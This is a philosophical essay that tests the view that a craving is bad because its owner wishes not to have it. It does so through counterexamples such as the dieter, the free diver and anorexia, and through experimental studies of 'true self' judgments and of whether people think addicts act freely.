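The second line means that he would rather prefer abstaining to smoking than prefer smoking to abstaining. His two attitudes are consistent because one ranks ways of behaving and the other ranks preferences he might have. He would contradict himself if he held both S pref A and A pref S, which rank the same two things in opposite orders.

It is still fair to ask whether both rankings could come from a single view of what is good. They can, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the smoker never smokes unless he prefers to, and scores the remaining possibilities like this:

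| What happens | His score |
|---|---|
| He prefers smoking, and smokes | 6 |
| He prefers smoking, but goes without | 2 |
| He prefers abstaining, and abstains | 10 |

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a prospect is the average of the scores of the ways it could come true, weighted by the probability of each given that the prospect comes true. Suppose the smoker thinks that if he abstained today, there is a nine in ten chance that he would still prefer smoking and be miserable all day. Then abstaining has a desirability of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8, and smoking has a desirability of 6, so he prefers smoking. Suppose he also thinks that while he prefers smoking, he gets to smoke nine days in ten. Then preferring smoking has a desirability of 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 5.6, and preferring abstaining has a desirability of 10, so he prefers to prefer abstaining.

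The smoker can rank smoking above abstaining, and the preference for abstaining above the preference for smoking, only because he can abstain while still preferring to smoke. If he were certain that he would smoke exactly when he preferred to, smoking would be as desirable to him as preferring to smoke, and abstaining as desirable as preferring to abstain. His two rankings would then have to agree. But real smokers know that a day without cigarettes usually leaves the craving in place, so a fully rational person can prefer a preference he doesn't have. If the smoker came to believe that abstaining today would very probably end his preference for smoking, he would rank abstaining above smoking and want to stop.

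The psychologist Keith Stanovich describes a similar smoker, John, in *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, and adds a third level. John wants to smoke but wishes he didn't want to. He may rank that wish above his desire to smoke, in which case he is more likely to see a doctor or stay out of smoky bars. Or he may rank the desire higher. He then still has the wish, but it is weak, and Stanovich suspects that it may fade over time. This is a problem for a simple version of the disavowal criterion. If John would not give up a single cigarette for his wish, it is hard to believe that the wish makes his craving bad.

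Stanovich also thinks the conflict causes problems even though it involves no contradiction. Trying to bring the levels into line can make a person's first-order preferences vary more with circumstances and break the usual rules of consistent choice.

There is more than one way to understand a preference about a preference. The economic model in Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* takes preferring a preference to mean preferring to behave as if one had it. On that reading, a former smoker who wanted not to want cigarettes has got what he wanted if he never smokes, even if he craves a cigarette every hour. But most people who disavow a craving also want the craving itself to go away, so the disavowal view needs a more demanding reading, on which the preference is about what one wants as well as what one does.

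### What the criterion has in its favor

This view judges addiction by the addict's own standard. Someone who tells a heavy drinker that his drinking is bad for him relies on some idea of a good life, and the drinker may reasonably have a different one. He might value a sociable life over a long one. But if he wishes he did not want to drink, others can say that his desire is unwelcome without imposing their values on him. This makes the view especially attractive for habits that other people find distasteful, since they are quick to call such habits addictions.

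This criterion also separates addiction from love and hunger. Someone newly in love may think about one person all day, neglect work, ignore the warnings of friends and feel wretched when the other person is away. This desire would count as a craving if we judged it only by its strength or persistence. But most people are glad to be in love, just as they are glad to have an appetite for dinner. When a woman is still in love with a man who treats her badly and longs to be over him, people sometimes say that she is addicted to him. The criterion may work less well for other desires, such as a mild, unwelcome liking for ice cream.

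Disavowal is also evidence that something is wrong. In *What is it like to be an addict*, the philosopher Owen Flanagan describes telling himself, his loved ones and mental health professionals that he sincerely wanted not to use, and then using, again and again. Most desires weaken at least a little when a person sees enough reason against them. Holton and Berridge say that an addictive desire becomes insulated from the considerations that would normally undermine it, so an addict may know he is about to lose his family, friends and job and still take the drug. They add that he need not enjoy it or expect to. If a desire is as strong as ever after a person has sincerely rejected it for years, it probably isn't responding to his judgment.

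This is a good reason to take disavowal seriously, but it supports a weaker claim than the disavowal view. Just as a fever is evidence of an infection but isn't what makes the infection bad, a wish to be rid of a craving might be a reliable sign that the craving is doing damage or is out of control, and that damage or loss of control might be all that is bad about it.

Disavowal by itself is weak even as evidence. *What You Want To Want*, a Cosmos Institute essay on phones, cites a survey of more than 3,000 students in which 74% said they had tried to cut down the time they spent on their phones. The essay points out that wanting to do less of something is different from being unable to, since most people also say they would like to sleep more. The essay's test is whether a first-order desire consistently overrules a second-order one. That is more informative than regret, but it brings in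 the person's control over the desire, whereas the disavowal view holds that rejecting the desire is enough to make addiction bad.

### What follows for the willing addict

The willing addict is glad to have his craving, so the disavowal criterion implies either that he is not an addict or that his craving is not bad, at least not for the reason the criterion gives. It implies the same about the contented coffee drinker, and many people will accept this more readily about her than about him.

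The willing addict may be ill, poor and a burden to his friends. A defender of this view can accept that all of this is bad and still deny that the craving itself is. On this view, his life is bad in the same way it would be if he had lost his health and money to mountaineering.

The view also has a consequence that is harder to accept. If the smoker's craving is bad only because he rejects it, then accepting it would solve the problem as well as losing it would. A friend who talked him into liking his habit would do him as much good, in this respect, as a doctor who cured it. That is sensible when a man torments himself over a harmless sweet tooth. It seems absurd for heroin, though perhaps partly because heroin does other harm, which the friend's talk would leave in place.

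The defender might instead appeal to what the willing addict *would* disavow. Under Lewis's ideal conditions, the addict would vividly imagine a life in which he wanted other things, and he might then wish that he wanted them. Under the gratitude test, he might be thankful a year after somebody had forced him to stop. But a year of enforced abstinence changes a person, and that change may explain his gratitude. A devoted violinist who was forced to give up music might also be content with her new life a year later, and that would not show that her love of music had been bad. And if the willing addict fully imagined the other life and was still as delighted with his craving as before, the defender would have to say that the craving is fine.

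### Not Frankfurt's theory of addiction

People often credit Frankfurt with the disavowal criterion. The Cosmos Institute's phone essay originally did something like this. A reader, whom the essay's writers address as Carl, objected in the comments that there is no "Frankfurt framework" for addiction, because Frankfurt used addiction as an illustration and did not offer a theory or definition of it. The writers agreed and changed the essay to say that Frankfurt used addiction as an example of conflict between first-order and second-order desires.

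The reader was right, since Frankfurt's willing addict is addicted without disavowing any of his desires. The amended essay still defines addiction as the "structural inability to make one's second-order desires effective", but now as its own working definition. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the willing addict for as long as he is content, since the desire he wants to act on is the one that moves him.

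## Oxygen, ice cream and other counterexamples

The willing addict is a problem for the disavowal view because he is addicted and doesn't mind. The opposite problem is that people wish they didn't have some desires that do them no harm, and sometimes desires that keep them alive. If wishing not to have a desire makes it bad, then these desires are bad too.

### The dieter and his brother

A man on a diet loves ice cream and wishes he didn't. He buys a cone most Saturdays, enjoys it, and is annoyed with himself on the way home. The desire isn't very strong, and he could walk past the shop if he tried, but he would gladly take a pill that ended it. His brother likes ice cream just as much, eats it as often and is in the same health, but has never wished to like it less. Here is an argument that the dieter's wish does not make his desire bad:

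1. On the disavowal view, a person's wish not to have a desire is enough to make the desire bad.
2. The dieter wishes not to have his desire for ice cream.
3. So, on the disavowal view, the dieter's desire is bad.
4. His brother's desire for ice cream is not bad.
5. The two desires are alike, except that the dieter wishes his away.
6. Wishing a desire away does not make it bad if it would otherwise have been fine.
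7. So the dieter's desire is not bad, and the disavowal view is false.

A defender of the disavowal view will reject step 6, because it denies what the view asserts. To argue for step 6, we have to be clear about what we are calling bad, which could be having the desire, satisfying it, or being in conflict over it.

The desire does the dieter very little harm. He notices the shop, thinks about pistachio for a minute and looks forward to Saturday. His brother does the same and considers it one of the small pleasures of the week.

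Satisfying the desire gives the dieter five minutes of pleasure and some calories. If the calories are bad for him, they are equally bad for his brother. Unlike his brother, he also sets back a diet he cares about. But a plate of chips would set it back just as much, even if he had never wished to stop wanting chips, so the damage to his diet comes from what he eats rather than from his wish to be rid of the desire.

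Only the dieter is in conflict, and the conflict is unpleasant. But the conflict requires both a desire and a wish to be rid of it, and would end if either went away. We could just as well say that the wish spoils a harmless pleasure.

A defender could answer that it is bad for people not to get what they want, so the dieter's desire for ice cream is bad for him because it frustrates his desire not to want it. That may be right, but a short man who wishes he were tall is badly off in the same way, and this shows little about whether being short is bad in itself. The answer also has an odd result. If a vain dieter hates his sweet tooth more than a weary heroin user hates his craving, the dieter is worse off in this respect.

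The ice cream case is strongest against the claim that disavowal makes a desire addictive, since hardly anyone would seriously call a Saturday cone an addiction. It also shows that if disavowal makes a desire bad, the badness can be trivial, so something else must explain why addiction is often terrible. The case does not refute a view that combines disavowal with some further condition, or the claim that every addict disavows his craving.

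Ice cream is a better example than heroin because few people have strong moral feelings about it, while most already think that taking heroin is bad. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog calls it "cheating" to study second-order desires with cases like heroin, since our reaction may have nothing to do with the person's attitude to the desire.

Somebody might say that ice cream is more like a drug than it seems. Astral Codex Ten's *Microaddictions* describes an attempt at mindful eating in which only the first few bites tasted good, and the blogger briefly felt worse afterward than before the meal. The blogger compares this to tolerance and withdrawal, compressed into a twenty-minute dinner, but warns that the idea is very speculative. If it is right, the dieter may be very slightly addicted. But his brother, who eats the same ice cream in the same way, would be slightly addicted too,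 so the wish would again make no difference.

The dieter's wish may also have a silly source. Zürcher, Elger and Trachsel (2019), in *The notion of free will and its ethical relevance for decision-making capacity*, imagine someone who allows himself one cone a week and fully endorses his desire for it. They argue that his endorsement counts even if it results from an urge for sugar and happy childhood memories, because a desire can have causes and still be one that the person has reflected on and accepted. If so, a wish to be rid of a desire can also have causes and still be the person's own. If the dieter's wish comes from an unkind remark about his stomach, then on the disavowal view the remark has made his desire for ice cream bad.

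### Needing air

The desire for air is as strong as any craving. Anyone who holds their breath feels it within a minute or two and soon can think of nothing else. It always returns, and ignoring it brings distress, then unconsciousness, and eventually death. Yet almost nobody thinks there is anything wrong with wanting to breathe. So a desire can be strong and impossible to hold out against, and we can depend on its object, without the desire being bad or addictive.

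The desire for oxygen is a counterexample to the view that a craving is bad because it is powerful, or because we suffer without the thing we crave. It is not a counterexample to the disavowal criterion, which says that addicts "don't want to want" their drug. Hardly anyone wishes not to want air, so the criterion correctly implies that the desire for air is neither an addiction nor bad.

Some people accept that needing air is bad. In the message-board thread *Do you think addiction in of itself is bad?*, one participant argued that we would be better off if we could do without food, water and oxygen, and that being "addicted" to water is worse than being immune to thirst. Another replied that, by the same reasoning, being addicted to life is worse than death. The first participant has a point, because a person who needed no air could not drown. But it would also be better to be able to fly,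 and there is nothing wrong with people who can't. The argument also confuses the need for air with the desire for it. We might be better off without the need, but while we have the need, the desire protects us.

The oxygen case becomes a test of disavowal if we change it a little. Suppose a free diver, who goes down on a single breath, wishes he didn't want air. The urge to breathe comes mainly from carbon dioxide building up in the blood, much less from a shortage of oxygen. Swimmers who breathe hard and fast before going under lower their carbon dioxide, so they feel the urge later, and some of them black out and drown. If the diver lost his urge to breathe but still needed air, he would be in great danger. His desire is powerful, disavowed and eventually irresistible, yet it is good for him to have it and to satisfy it. This is a stronger case against the disavowal view than the dieter's,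 because the diver's desire is beneficial, not just harmless.

It is not entirely clear what the diver wishes for, though. He may wish that he needed no air, so that the urge to breathe would be pointless and go away. He can wish this and still be glad that, as things are, he wants to breathe. If he wishes to lose the urge while still needing air, he has probably forgotten what the urge is for. A defender of the disavowal view could fairly say that a diver who was thinking clearly would want the urge to be weaker, but would not really disavow it.

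### Natural and acquired appetites

Kershnar and Kelly, who disagreed about harmless addictions in the University at Buffalo's online discussion *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), also argued there about air and water. Kershnar imagined a healthy, flourishing person whose desires to drink, eat and sleep are as frequent and strong as a heroin addict's desire for heroin, and undermine his control just as much. We would not call him an addict. Kershnar concluded that an addictive desire must be unhealthy, because health is the most salient difference between the two people.

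Heroin addiction and thirst differ in other ways besides health, however. The heroin addict acquired his desire by taking heroin, whereas nobody acquires thirst by drinking. A defender of the disavowal criterion could add that many heroin addicts reject their desire, while people rarely reject their thirst. Kershnar needs a reason for choosing health over these other differences.

Kelly replied that the impulse to breathe comes from the autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious direction, and is not a desire in the sense that matters for addiction. He thought the same of the basic appetite for water, but he also thought that a person could develop further desires for water through repetition and reward, and could become addicted to it if they systematically failed to control those desires. To distinguish these desires from bodily urges, he used a theory by the philosophers Nomy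 Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, which holds that to desire something is roughly to represent getting it as a reward.

This distinction works better for breathing, which mostly happens without our thinking about it, than for thirst. Thirsty people think about water and go to some trouble to get it. Kelly himself said later in the discussion that, on the reward theory, some desires are innate, because evolution has led us to represent certain things as rewards. Water is surely one of them. If so, thirst does involve a desire, and we need some other difference between it and a craving for cigarettes.

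Gary Watson, who distinguished wanting a thing from valuing it, later suggested such a difference in "Disordered Appetites" (1999). He treats addictions as acquired appetites. Like hunger, a craving for nicotine keeps coming back, takes over a person's attention and is unpleasant to ignore. But hunger is natural, and nobody has an appetite for nicotine until they have had some. This explains, without mentioning second-order desires, why we are not addicted to air. As a participant in another online exchange pointed out, a baby can live without ever tasting alcohol but not without air.

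MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Watson raise the question of whether we still need to call addiction an acquired appetite, given what neuroscience has found. The idea of an acquired appetite fits at least one account from neuroscience quite well. Dill and Richard Holton discuss the theory of incentive salience, which holds that repeated drug use makes a drug, and anything that reminds the user of it, increasingly attractive. They argue that the resulting desires are the same in nature as many that non-addicts have, but that people acquire them differently, which affects how strong they are.

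How a person acquired a desire doesn't settle whether it is bad. People acquire tastes for olives and opera, sometimes with effort. Watson's account helps us say which desires are addictions, and it answers the oxygen example because we don't acquire our need for oxygen. But the contented coffee drinker also has an acquired appetite.

Summers (2015), in *What is Wrong with Addiction*, also starts from the resemblance between addictions and appetites. Summers points out that the usual clinical criteria have trouble separating addictions from hunger and thirst, and from strong passions such as a serious hobby or raising children. Summers argues that the simplest explanation of the difference is that an addict misjudges the value of something and is wrong to act as she does. On this account, breathing is not an addiction because it involves no mistake, and the dieter's Saturday cone doesn't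 seem to involve much of one either. But the account doesn't support the disavowal view, because an addict can overvalue a drug without wishing she didn't want it.

### Larry, Mimi and hunger

An online essay about second-order desires compares two invented people. Mimi is addicted to heroin, and her desire for it upsets her so much that she might go to rehab to get rid of it. Larry is a gay man who grew up believing that homosexuality is gross and wrong. He is attracted to his friend Ted and desperately wants not to be. Both want something they do not want to want. The author would not say that at heart Mimi just wants heroin, but thinks it natural to say that Larry is a gay man whose upbringing gave him a wish that is foreign to him.

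Larry's attraction to Ted could lead to one of the best things in his life. On the disavowal view, his upbringing made that attraction bad by teaching him to hate it. The view also implies that accepting a desire is as good a remedy as losing it, but Larry would be much better off accepting his attraction, and Mimi would be much better off losing her craving.

One reader of the essay objected that it is not always clear which desire is first-order. Larry may feel disgust when he thinks about sex with men, which makes him want to avoid it. He may also like Ted and wish that God were less strict. On this description, his first-order desire is to avoid sex with men, and his reflective wish favors his attraction to Ted. A real person in Larry's position might have all of these attitudes at once, so we could not simply say that he disavows his attraction to Ted.

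Anorexia nervosa is an illness in which people restrict what they eat, sometimes until they are dangerously thin. Many still feel hungry, and some are ashamed of their hunger and wish it would stop. They disavow a desire for something they badly need. Having the desire is good, since it pushes them toward food, and satisfying it is better still. The conflict over it is miserable, but they would be in more danger if it ended because their hunger had gone.

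Larry and the person with anorexia may feel that their desires are outside forces, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict does, but it is doubtful that this feeling is a good guide. Schroeder and Arpaly argue in "Alienation and Externality" (1999) that our intuitions about which desires are external to a person depend more on feelings of alienation than on the structure of the person's will. Someone's upbringing can make him feel alienated from a desire that matters a great deal to him.

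In another paper, "Praise, Blame and the Whole Self" (1999), Arpaly and Schroeder propose that a person's action reflects on him more when its motives are well integrated with his other beliefs and desires. On this view, it doesn't matter whether a desire is about other desires. This might distinguish Mimi from Larry. Mimi's craving probably conflicts with most of what she cares about, whereas Larry's attraction fits well with his hopes for affection and companionship and conflicts mainly with one thing he was taught. But being well integrated doesn't make a motive good, since a lifelong bully's contempt for weaker people, for example, may fit with everything else he thinks and wants.

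### Acting well by accident, and wanting badly on purpose

Arpaly's other examples concern people whose better side is the one they reject. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he believes he ought to turn Jim in. When he has the chance, he can't bring himself to do it, and he blames his own weakness. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he is moved by Jim's humanity, even though he does not recognize it as a moral reason. Huck's conflict is between his sympathy and his judgment, which is not quite disavowal, but we can easily suppose that he also wishes he felt less for Jim. If so, his sympathy is a disavowed desire that defeats his resolutions, and it is also the best thing about him.

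Arpaly argues that people can also act rationally against their own judgment. In "On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment" (2000), she describes Emily, a graduate student who has always believed she should get a doctorate in chemistry. Emily grows restless and sad in the program, for reasons that are good reasons for someone like her to leave. One day she quits on impulse and scolds herself for being irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily acted quite rationally, because her feelings responded to considerations that her judgment ignored. Emily might well have wished she didn't want to quit, but that would not have been a sign that the desire was bad for her.

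A person can also endorse a bad desire. Suppose a landlord enjoys frightening his tenants, approves of this side of himself, and would refuse a pill that made him kinder. He does not disavow his desire, but it is still vicious. A defender of the disavowal view might answer that the view concerns only what is bad for the person who has the desire, and that the landlord's desire is morally bad but not bad for him. This answer does not cover anorexia, because a person with anorexia may want to lose more and more weight, be proud of wanting to, and die as a result.

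Zürcher and colleagues give a similar warning about harmony within the will. They defend Frankfurt's theory as a way to judge whether patients can make their own medical decisions. In their view, a doctor who finds no broad and unsolvable conflict between what a patient wants and what he wants to want can conclude that the patient's will is free. Even highly immoral or repulsive wishes can be freely willed, they say, if they fit the patient's values and beliefs. Such a fit may be a good reason to let people decide for themselves, but it would be a poor reason to call their desires good.

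These endorsed desires refute the claim that a desire is bad only if its owner disavows it. Defenders of the disavowal view can drop that claim and allow that some desires are bad for other reasons. But then they can't infer that the willing addict's craving is fine from the fact that he likes having it.

### Attempts to repair the disavowal view

Larry's wish seems to rest on a mistake, so a defender might count only informed second-order desires, those a person would keep if he knew the relevant facts. Someone who accepts Lewis's theory of value already needs such a condition. If Larry came to see that there is nothing wrong with being gay, he would presumably stop wishing his attraction away. Mimi probably wants to be rid of her craving because heroin keeps her from goals she cares about, and learning more about heroin would not change that. One reader of the essay imagined a new heroin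 without the health problems or the loss of motivation, and thought that wanting it would bother Mimi much less. If it bothered her just as much, the reader suggested, her wish to be rid of the craving might be left over from her experience of the old drug.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as information. The same reader compared people who think homosexuality is wrong to people who have concluded that 11 is not a prime number. Another replied that Larry's parents would make the same comparison with 9 in place of 11, so that Larry is the one who is mistaken. We can't tell which comparison is right unless we already know whether anything is wrong with Larry's desire. If that counts as information, then Larry would accept his desire because it is fine, and his attitude is not what makes it fine. If only non-moral facts count, a devout man could know all of them and still wish he were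 straight.

Well-informed people also wish they didn't have certain harmless desires, for practical reasons. A boxer who has to make a weight limit by Friday may be right to wish he didn't want ice cream. Larry might have no moral objection to being gay but live where there are very few gay men, be unable to move, and sensibly wish he were attracted to women. People can also wish for a desire they lack. The essay describes a sleepy person who hates the taste of Mountain Dew, a soft drink, and wishes she liked it because the caffeine would wake her up. Liking the drink would be useful to her that afternoon, but we wouldn't say it is good in itself.

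In its essay on phones, the Cosmos Institute asked whether a first-order desire consistently overrules a second-order one. A defender of the disavowal view could add this condition and say that a desire is bad if its owner disavows it and it defeats his efforts to resist it. The dieter's desire for ice cream would then not count as bad, because he could skip his cone. But the diver's desire to breathe still would, because everyone who tries to stop breathing fails. So would the hunger of a person with anorexia when it defeats her efforts not to eat, even though she needs to eat.

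Defenders could then borrow Watson's idea and also require that the desire be acquired. This excludes the desires for air and food, and it describes addiction fairly well, since it fits the unhappy smoker and leaves out the dieter. But an acquired desire can meet all of these conditions and still be good. Suppose a judge sentences a ruthless property developer to a hundred hours of work in a hospice. He comes to like sitting with the patients and keeps going after his sentence is over. The visits are bad for business, and he wishes he didn't want to make them. Every week he resolves to stay at the office, but he goes anyway. Whether or not we call this an addiction, the desire seems to be an improvement in him.

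A desire can also be a burden to someone who never gives in to it. In the discussion with Kelly, Kershnar imagined a "Super Spartan" who wants heroin as badly as any addict but is so disciplined that he never takes it. Kershnar thought that the Spartan was probably not addicted, and Kelly agreed, because the Spartan controls his desire. But it must be wretched to want heroin that much every day. If the craving is bad for him, that is because of how it feels and how much effort it takes to resist.

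It is also hard to say what it means to defeat someone's efforts. Watson, like Pickard, doubts that addicts' desires are literally irresistible. He thinks a person who gives in to appetite is more like a collaborator than a beaten resistance fighter, because the appetite partly wins him over. The MIT notes on Watson raise the question of whether the action is compulsive, or some of the thinking that goes with it. If an addict who gives in has partly changed his mind, he may for a while stop disavowing his desire.

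Some people would say instead that the conflict itself is what's bad. There are good reasons to think so. The dieter, Mimi and Larry are all in conflict, and it makes them unhappy. Zürcher and colleagues discuss Ms. X, a fictional patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder who cleans her house for hours every day. She would be very distressed if she stopped, but she no longer feels that the cleaning is her own behavior. Having to live like that is bad even if the house is spotless and nobody else minds.

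But if the conflict is the bad thing, then the craving is bad only as one half of it, and the wish to be rid of the craving is just as bad. That seriously weakens any account of what is wrong with craving heroin. It also leaves open which desire should change. Huck would have had less conflict if he had stopped caring about Jim, but he would have been a worse person. Neither the willing addict nor the wanton has this kind of conflict. Shackel says that addiction alienates a person from himself, which sounds like the same idea, but he calls it bad because addicts fail to live the worthwhile life they could and should live. A willing addict can fail in that way without feeling any conflict.

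The most modest repair treats disavowal only as evidence that something is wrong. The counterexamples don't refute this, because evidence can mislead. How good the evidence is depends on where the wish to be rid of a desire comes from. Zürcher and colleagues describe a patient who refuses an operation because of a phobia of general anesthesia. He knows his fear is irrational and wishes he didn't have it. His wish is good evidence because it rests on a belief about the danger of anesthesia that a doctor can check. Larry's wish comes from shame he was taught, and the person with anorexia may be ashamed of her hunger because she is ill.

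This repair gives up the central claim of the disavowal view, however, and makes the wish matter less once we know the reasons for it. If Mimi tells us that she has lost her friends and her work because of heroin, we already know much of why her craving is bad for her. Hearing that she wishes she didn't have it mainly adds that she is unhappy about it. The wish is more useful as evidence when a person can't say what is wrong, or when other people have been assuming that he is content.

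## What people judge when someone rejects their own desire

Even if wishing a desire away does little to make it bad, the disavowal view sounds convincing when the desire is for heroin. The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2024) offers an explanation in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*. His first example is Sandra, who is addicted to heroin. She badly wants another hit, but she wishes she could stop craving the drug and live differently. Many people feel that the craving is not part of who Sandra really is. Philosophers usually say they feel this way because she rejects the craving. Knobe thinks they feel this way because the craving is for heroin, and that her rejection plays no part.

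We can't tell from this case who is right, because Sandra rejects her desire and it is also a desire for something bad. So Knobe reverses the case. Sandra now has a visceral aversion to heroin and wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it and she wants to fit in. If rejecting a desire were what made it seem foreign, her aversion should seem foreign too, but Knobe says that people tend to see it as part of her true self.

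That still doesn't show that rejection makes no difference. Most of us think so badly of heroin that our opinion of it could hide a smaller effect. Knobe's remaining case is meant to remove that influence. Sandra, a student, has a strong desire to study subject A, but whenever she thinks about it she concludes that she ought to study subject B. She stays up at night reading about A and wishes she didn't want to. Knobe doesn't name the subjects, so the reader has no reason to think either is better.

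| What Sandra feels | What she wishes | The real Sandra, if rejection decides | The real Sandra, if goodness decides | What most people think, according to Knobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craves heroin | Not to crave it | Wants to stop | Wants to stop | Wants to stop |
| Is averse to heroin | Not to be averse | Wants to use heroin | Is averse to it | Is averse to it |
| Is drawn to subject A | To stop wanting A | Wants to study B | No prediction | Is drawn to A |

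The student's case is less neutral than it looks. A reader may well think it is good for students to study what they love, and Sandra's late nights suggest that she loves A. The only reason given for B is that she thinks she ought to study it, which could make B sound like her parents' idea. Knobe also gives no figures for the three cases, and his evidence comes mostly from experiments on related questions.

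### Experiments on the true self

In the best known of these studies, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 participants about someone "different from you in almost every way" who had changed. Some changes were for the better, some were for the worse, and some were neutral, such as switching from one kind of computer to another. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self (the deepest and most essential aspect of his being), his surface self (things he had learned from society or others), or neither. They attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad changes.

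In a further experiment with 201 people, the changes were politically charged, such as going from denying global warming to supporting the environment, or from atheism to religion. Liberals tended to see the true self in changes toward liberal values, and conservatives in changes toward conservative ones. People's own values therefore seem to affect what they think someone else is really like.

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, registered their methods in advance and repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. Each participant read four stories about good changes, four about bad ones and four about neutral ones. On average they credited the true self with 2.72 of the good changes, 2.14 of the bad and 1.46 of the neutral. The effect was about half the size that Newman and colleagues had reported. Partial eta squared, which is roughly the share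 of the variation in answers that the kind of change accounts for, was 0.20 instead of 0.39. The political effect was much larger, at 0.35 instead of 0.04. On a nine-point scale, liberals gave 6.11 to liberal changes and 4.89 to conservative ones, while conservatives gave 5.57 to liberal changes and 6.63 to conservative ones.

In the story about alcoholism, about 65% of those who read about a change for the better attributed it to the person's true self, compared with only about 35% of those who read about a change for the worse. This was the only one of the eight changes for the worse that clearly more people attributed to the surface self than to the true self. When a parent or a romantic partner changed for the worse, most people attributed the change to the true self.

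This result is hard to square with Knobe's explanation. Participants also rated how morally good or bad each change was, from −100 to 100. The change for the worse in the alcoholism story scored −51, while the other seven bad changes scored between −72 and −84. If badness were all that made a change seem foreign, alcoholism should have seemed less foreign than the rest. Perhaps readers assumed that the drinker hated drinking, as Frankfurt's unwilling addict hates his drug, or thought that people learn to drink from others, since learning from others was part of the definition of the surface self. This is only one story, and it doesn't describe what the drinker wanted to want.

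Newman and colleagues did test a rejected desire in their third experiment. Cullen, in *When do circumstances excuse?*, describes the case of a Christian man who, much like Larry in the previous section, is attracted to men but thinks homosexuality is immoral. Liberals were more likely to see the attraction as his true self, and conservatives were more likely to pick his belief that it is wrong. Both groups read about the same man, so his rejection of the desire can't explain why they disagreed. Of the three experiments, this one bears most directly on the disavowal view, but Lee and Feldman did not repeat it because they thought religion was too sensitive a topic and American attitudes to it changed too quickly.

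Cullen found something similar in how people explain behavior. Highly prejudiced participants were much more likely to favor explaining a sexual encounter between two men by something other than the men themselves, such as stress. We seem more willing to say that an action doesn't reflect who someone really is when we disapprove of it.

### Is the addict still the same person?

Families often say that an addicted relative has become a different person. Earp, Skorburg and colleagues (2018), in *Addiction, identity, morality*, ran six experiments on this with 3,620 Americans in total. In the first, participants read about Jim, a 27-year-old who had either become addicted to drugs or recovered from an addiction in the past year. They rated how much he had changed as a person, from 0 (exactly the same) to 100 (completely different). Jim scored 74 if he had become addicted and 65 if he had recovered.

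The gap between those two scores was not reliable. In the next experiment the scores were nearly identical (66.7 and 66.4), and in an exact repeat of the first, with 329 people, the gap was only about four points and not statistically significant. People still thought Jim had changed a great deal, whichever direction he changed in.

Earp and colleagues suspected that people were responding to a decline in Jim's character that they associated with drugs. So they wrote stories in which the drug clearly made him a better or a worse person. When an illegal recreational drug improved Jim, participants rated him as less changed than when the same drug made him worse (68 against 77). They also thought the improved Jim was closer to his true self, whether he had taken an illegal drug or a medicine. With medicine, however, they rated him as about equally changed whether he had become better or worse.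 The results still suggest that when families say an addict is no longer himself, they may mean that he lies and lets people down. That would be a complaint about his conduct, and it would apply equally to a man who had become a liar without taking any drug.

A referee pointed out that Frankfurt's theory might explain the results just as well, since people usually approve of their own good traits and reject their bad ones. The sixth experiment was designed to separate the two explanations. Before taking a medicine that changed his character, Jim wanted to be either a "bad boy" or "good old Jim", and the medicine then made him better or worse, so that he got the character he wanted in some versions and not in others. The 636 participants rated how far he ended up from his true self, with 0 as the nearest:

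| | Average distance from his true self (0–100) |
|---|---|
| He became a better person | 55 |
| He became a worse person | 81 |
| He had wanted the change | 59 |
| He had not wanted the change | 74 |

Participants rated Jim about 26 points further from his true self when he became worse, and about 14 points further when he hadn't wanted the change. Goodness mattered more, as Knobe would expect, but Jim's own attitude mattered too. Knobe's claim that rejection makes no difference is therefore too strong, at least for this case. The experiment doesn't quite match Sandra's case, because Jim's wish was about what kind of man to be and he formed it before the change, whereas Sandra rejects a craving she already has.

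### Do people think addicts are unfree by definition?

Experiments on the true self test whether people see a desire as the person's own. Other researchers have tested whether people think an addict acts freely. In *Ordinary people associate addiction with loss of free will*, Vonasch, Clark and colleagues (2017) had 201 people read about Mary, who speeds across town for mushrooms and nearly hits a car. In one version she wants psychedelic mushrooms to get high, and in the other she wants chanterelles for her birthday ravioli. The two stories describe her driving in the same words. Participants rated her freedom and control at 5.17 on a seven-point scale in the drug version and 5.61 in the ravioli version.

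The difference is real but small, and 5.17 is well above the middle of the scale, so most people thought Mary was largely free in both versions. People's answers to the five questions behind the score were also not very consistent with one another. The drug version differs from the dinner version in more than addiction, because buying psychedelics is usually illegal and many people disapprove of it.

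A second experiment comes closer to the contented coffee drinker and the unhappy smoker. Vonasch and colleagues randomly divided 121 people from a German university panel into three groups. One group of 40 read four stories about another Mary, each ending on a Friday night when she drinks a large amount of alcohol. In the first story she is only trying it. In the second she drinks every night, likes it and can't imagine stopping, and nobody around her sees a problem. In the third she is torn, her health and life have suffered, and she intends to quit. In the fourth she has been abstinent for a year and then drinks. The other two groups read the same stories with meat or chocolate in place of alcohol.

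Participants thought the contented drinker less free than the beginner, even though she doesn't disavow her desire. So if people associate addiction with lost freedom, they seem to do so even when the person isn't struggling against her desire. The torn drinker also seemed less free than the beginner, and by a wider margin (a standardized difference of 0.68, against 0.37 for the contented drinker). That might be because she rejects her drinking, but it might equally be because drinking has damaged her health. Mary seemed slightly freer when she ate meat regularly than when she first tried it. The results for chocolate were closer to those for alcohol than to those for meat, which is surprising if people were thinking only of drugs.

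Vonasch and colleagues also found that people who believe less in free will see more things as addictive, and that people use the belief that addiction takes away freedom in a self-serving way, attributing less free will to their own bad actions than to their good ones. The forum participant who suspected that people call themselves addicts to excuse their unpopular tastes may have been right about some of them. The source of the belief that addiction takes away freedom is less clear. Vonasch and colleagues point to public messages that addiction is a brain disease, but Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017), in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*, found that such explanations have only a modest effect on how much free will people attribute to addicts.

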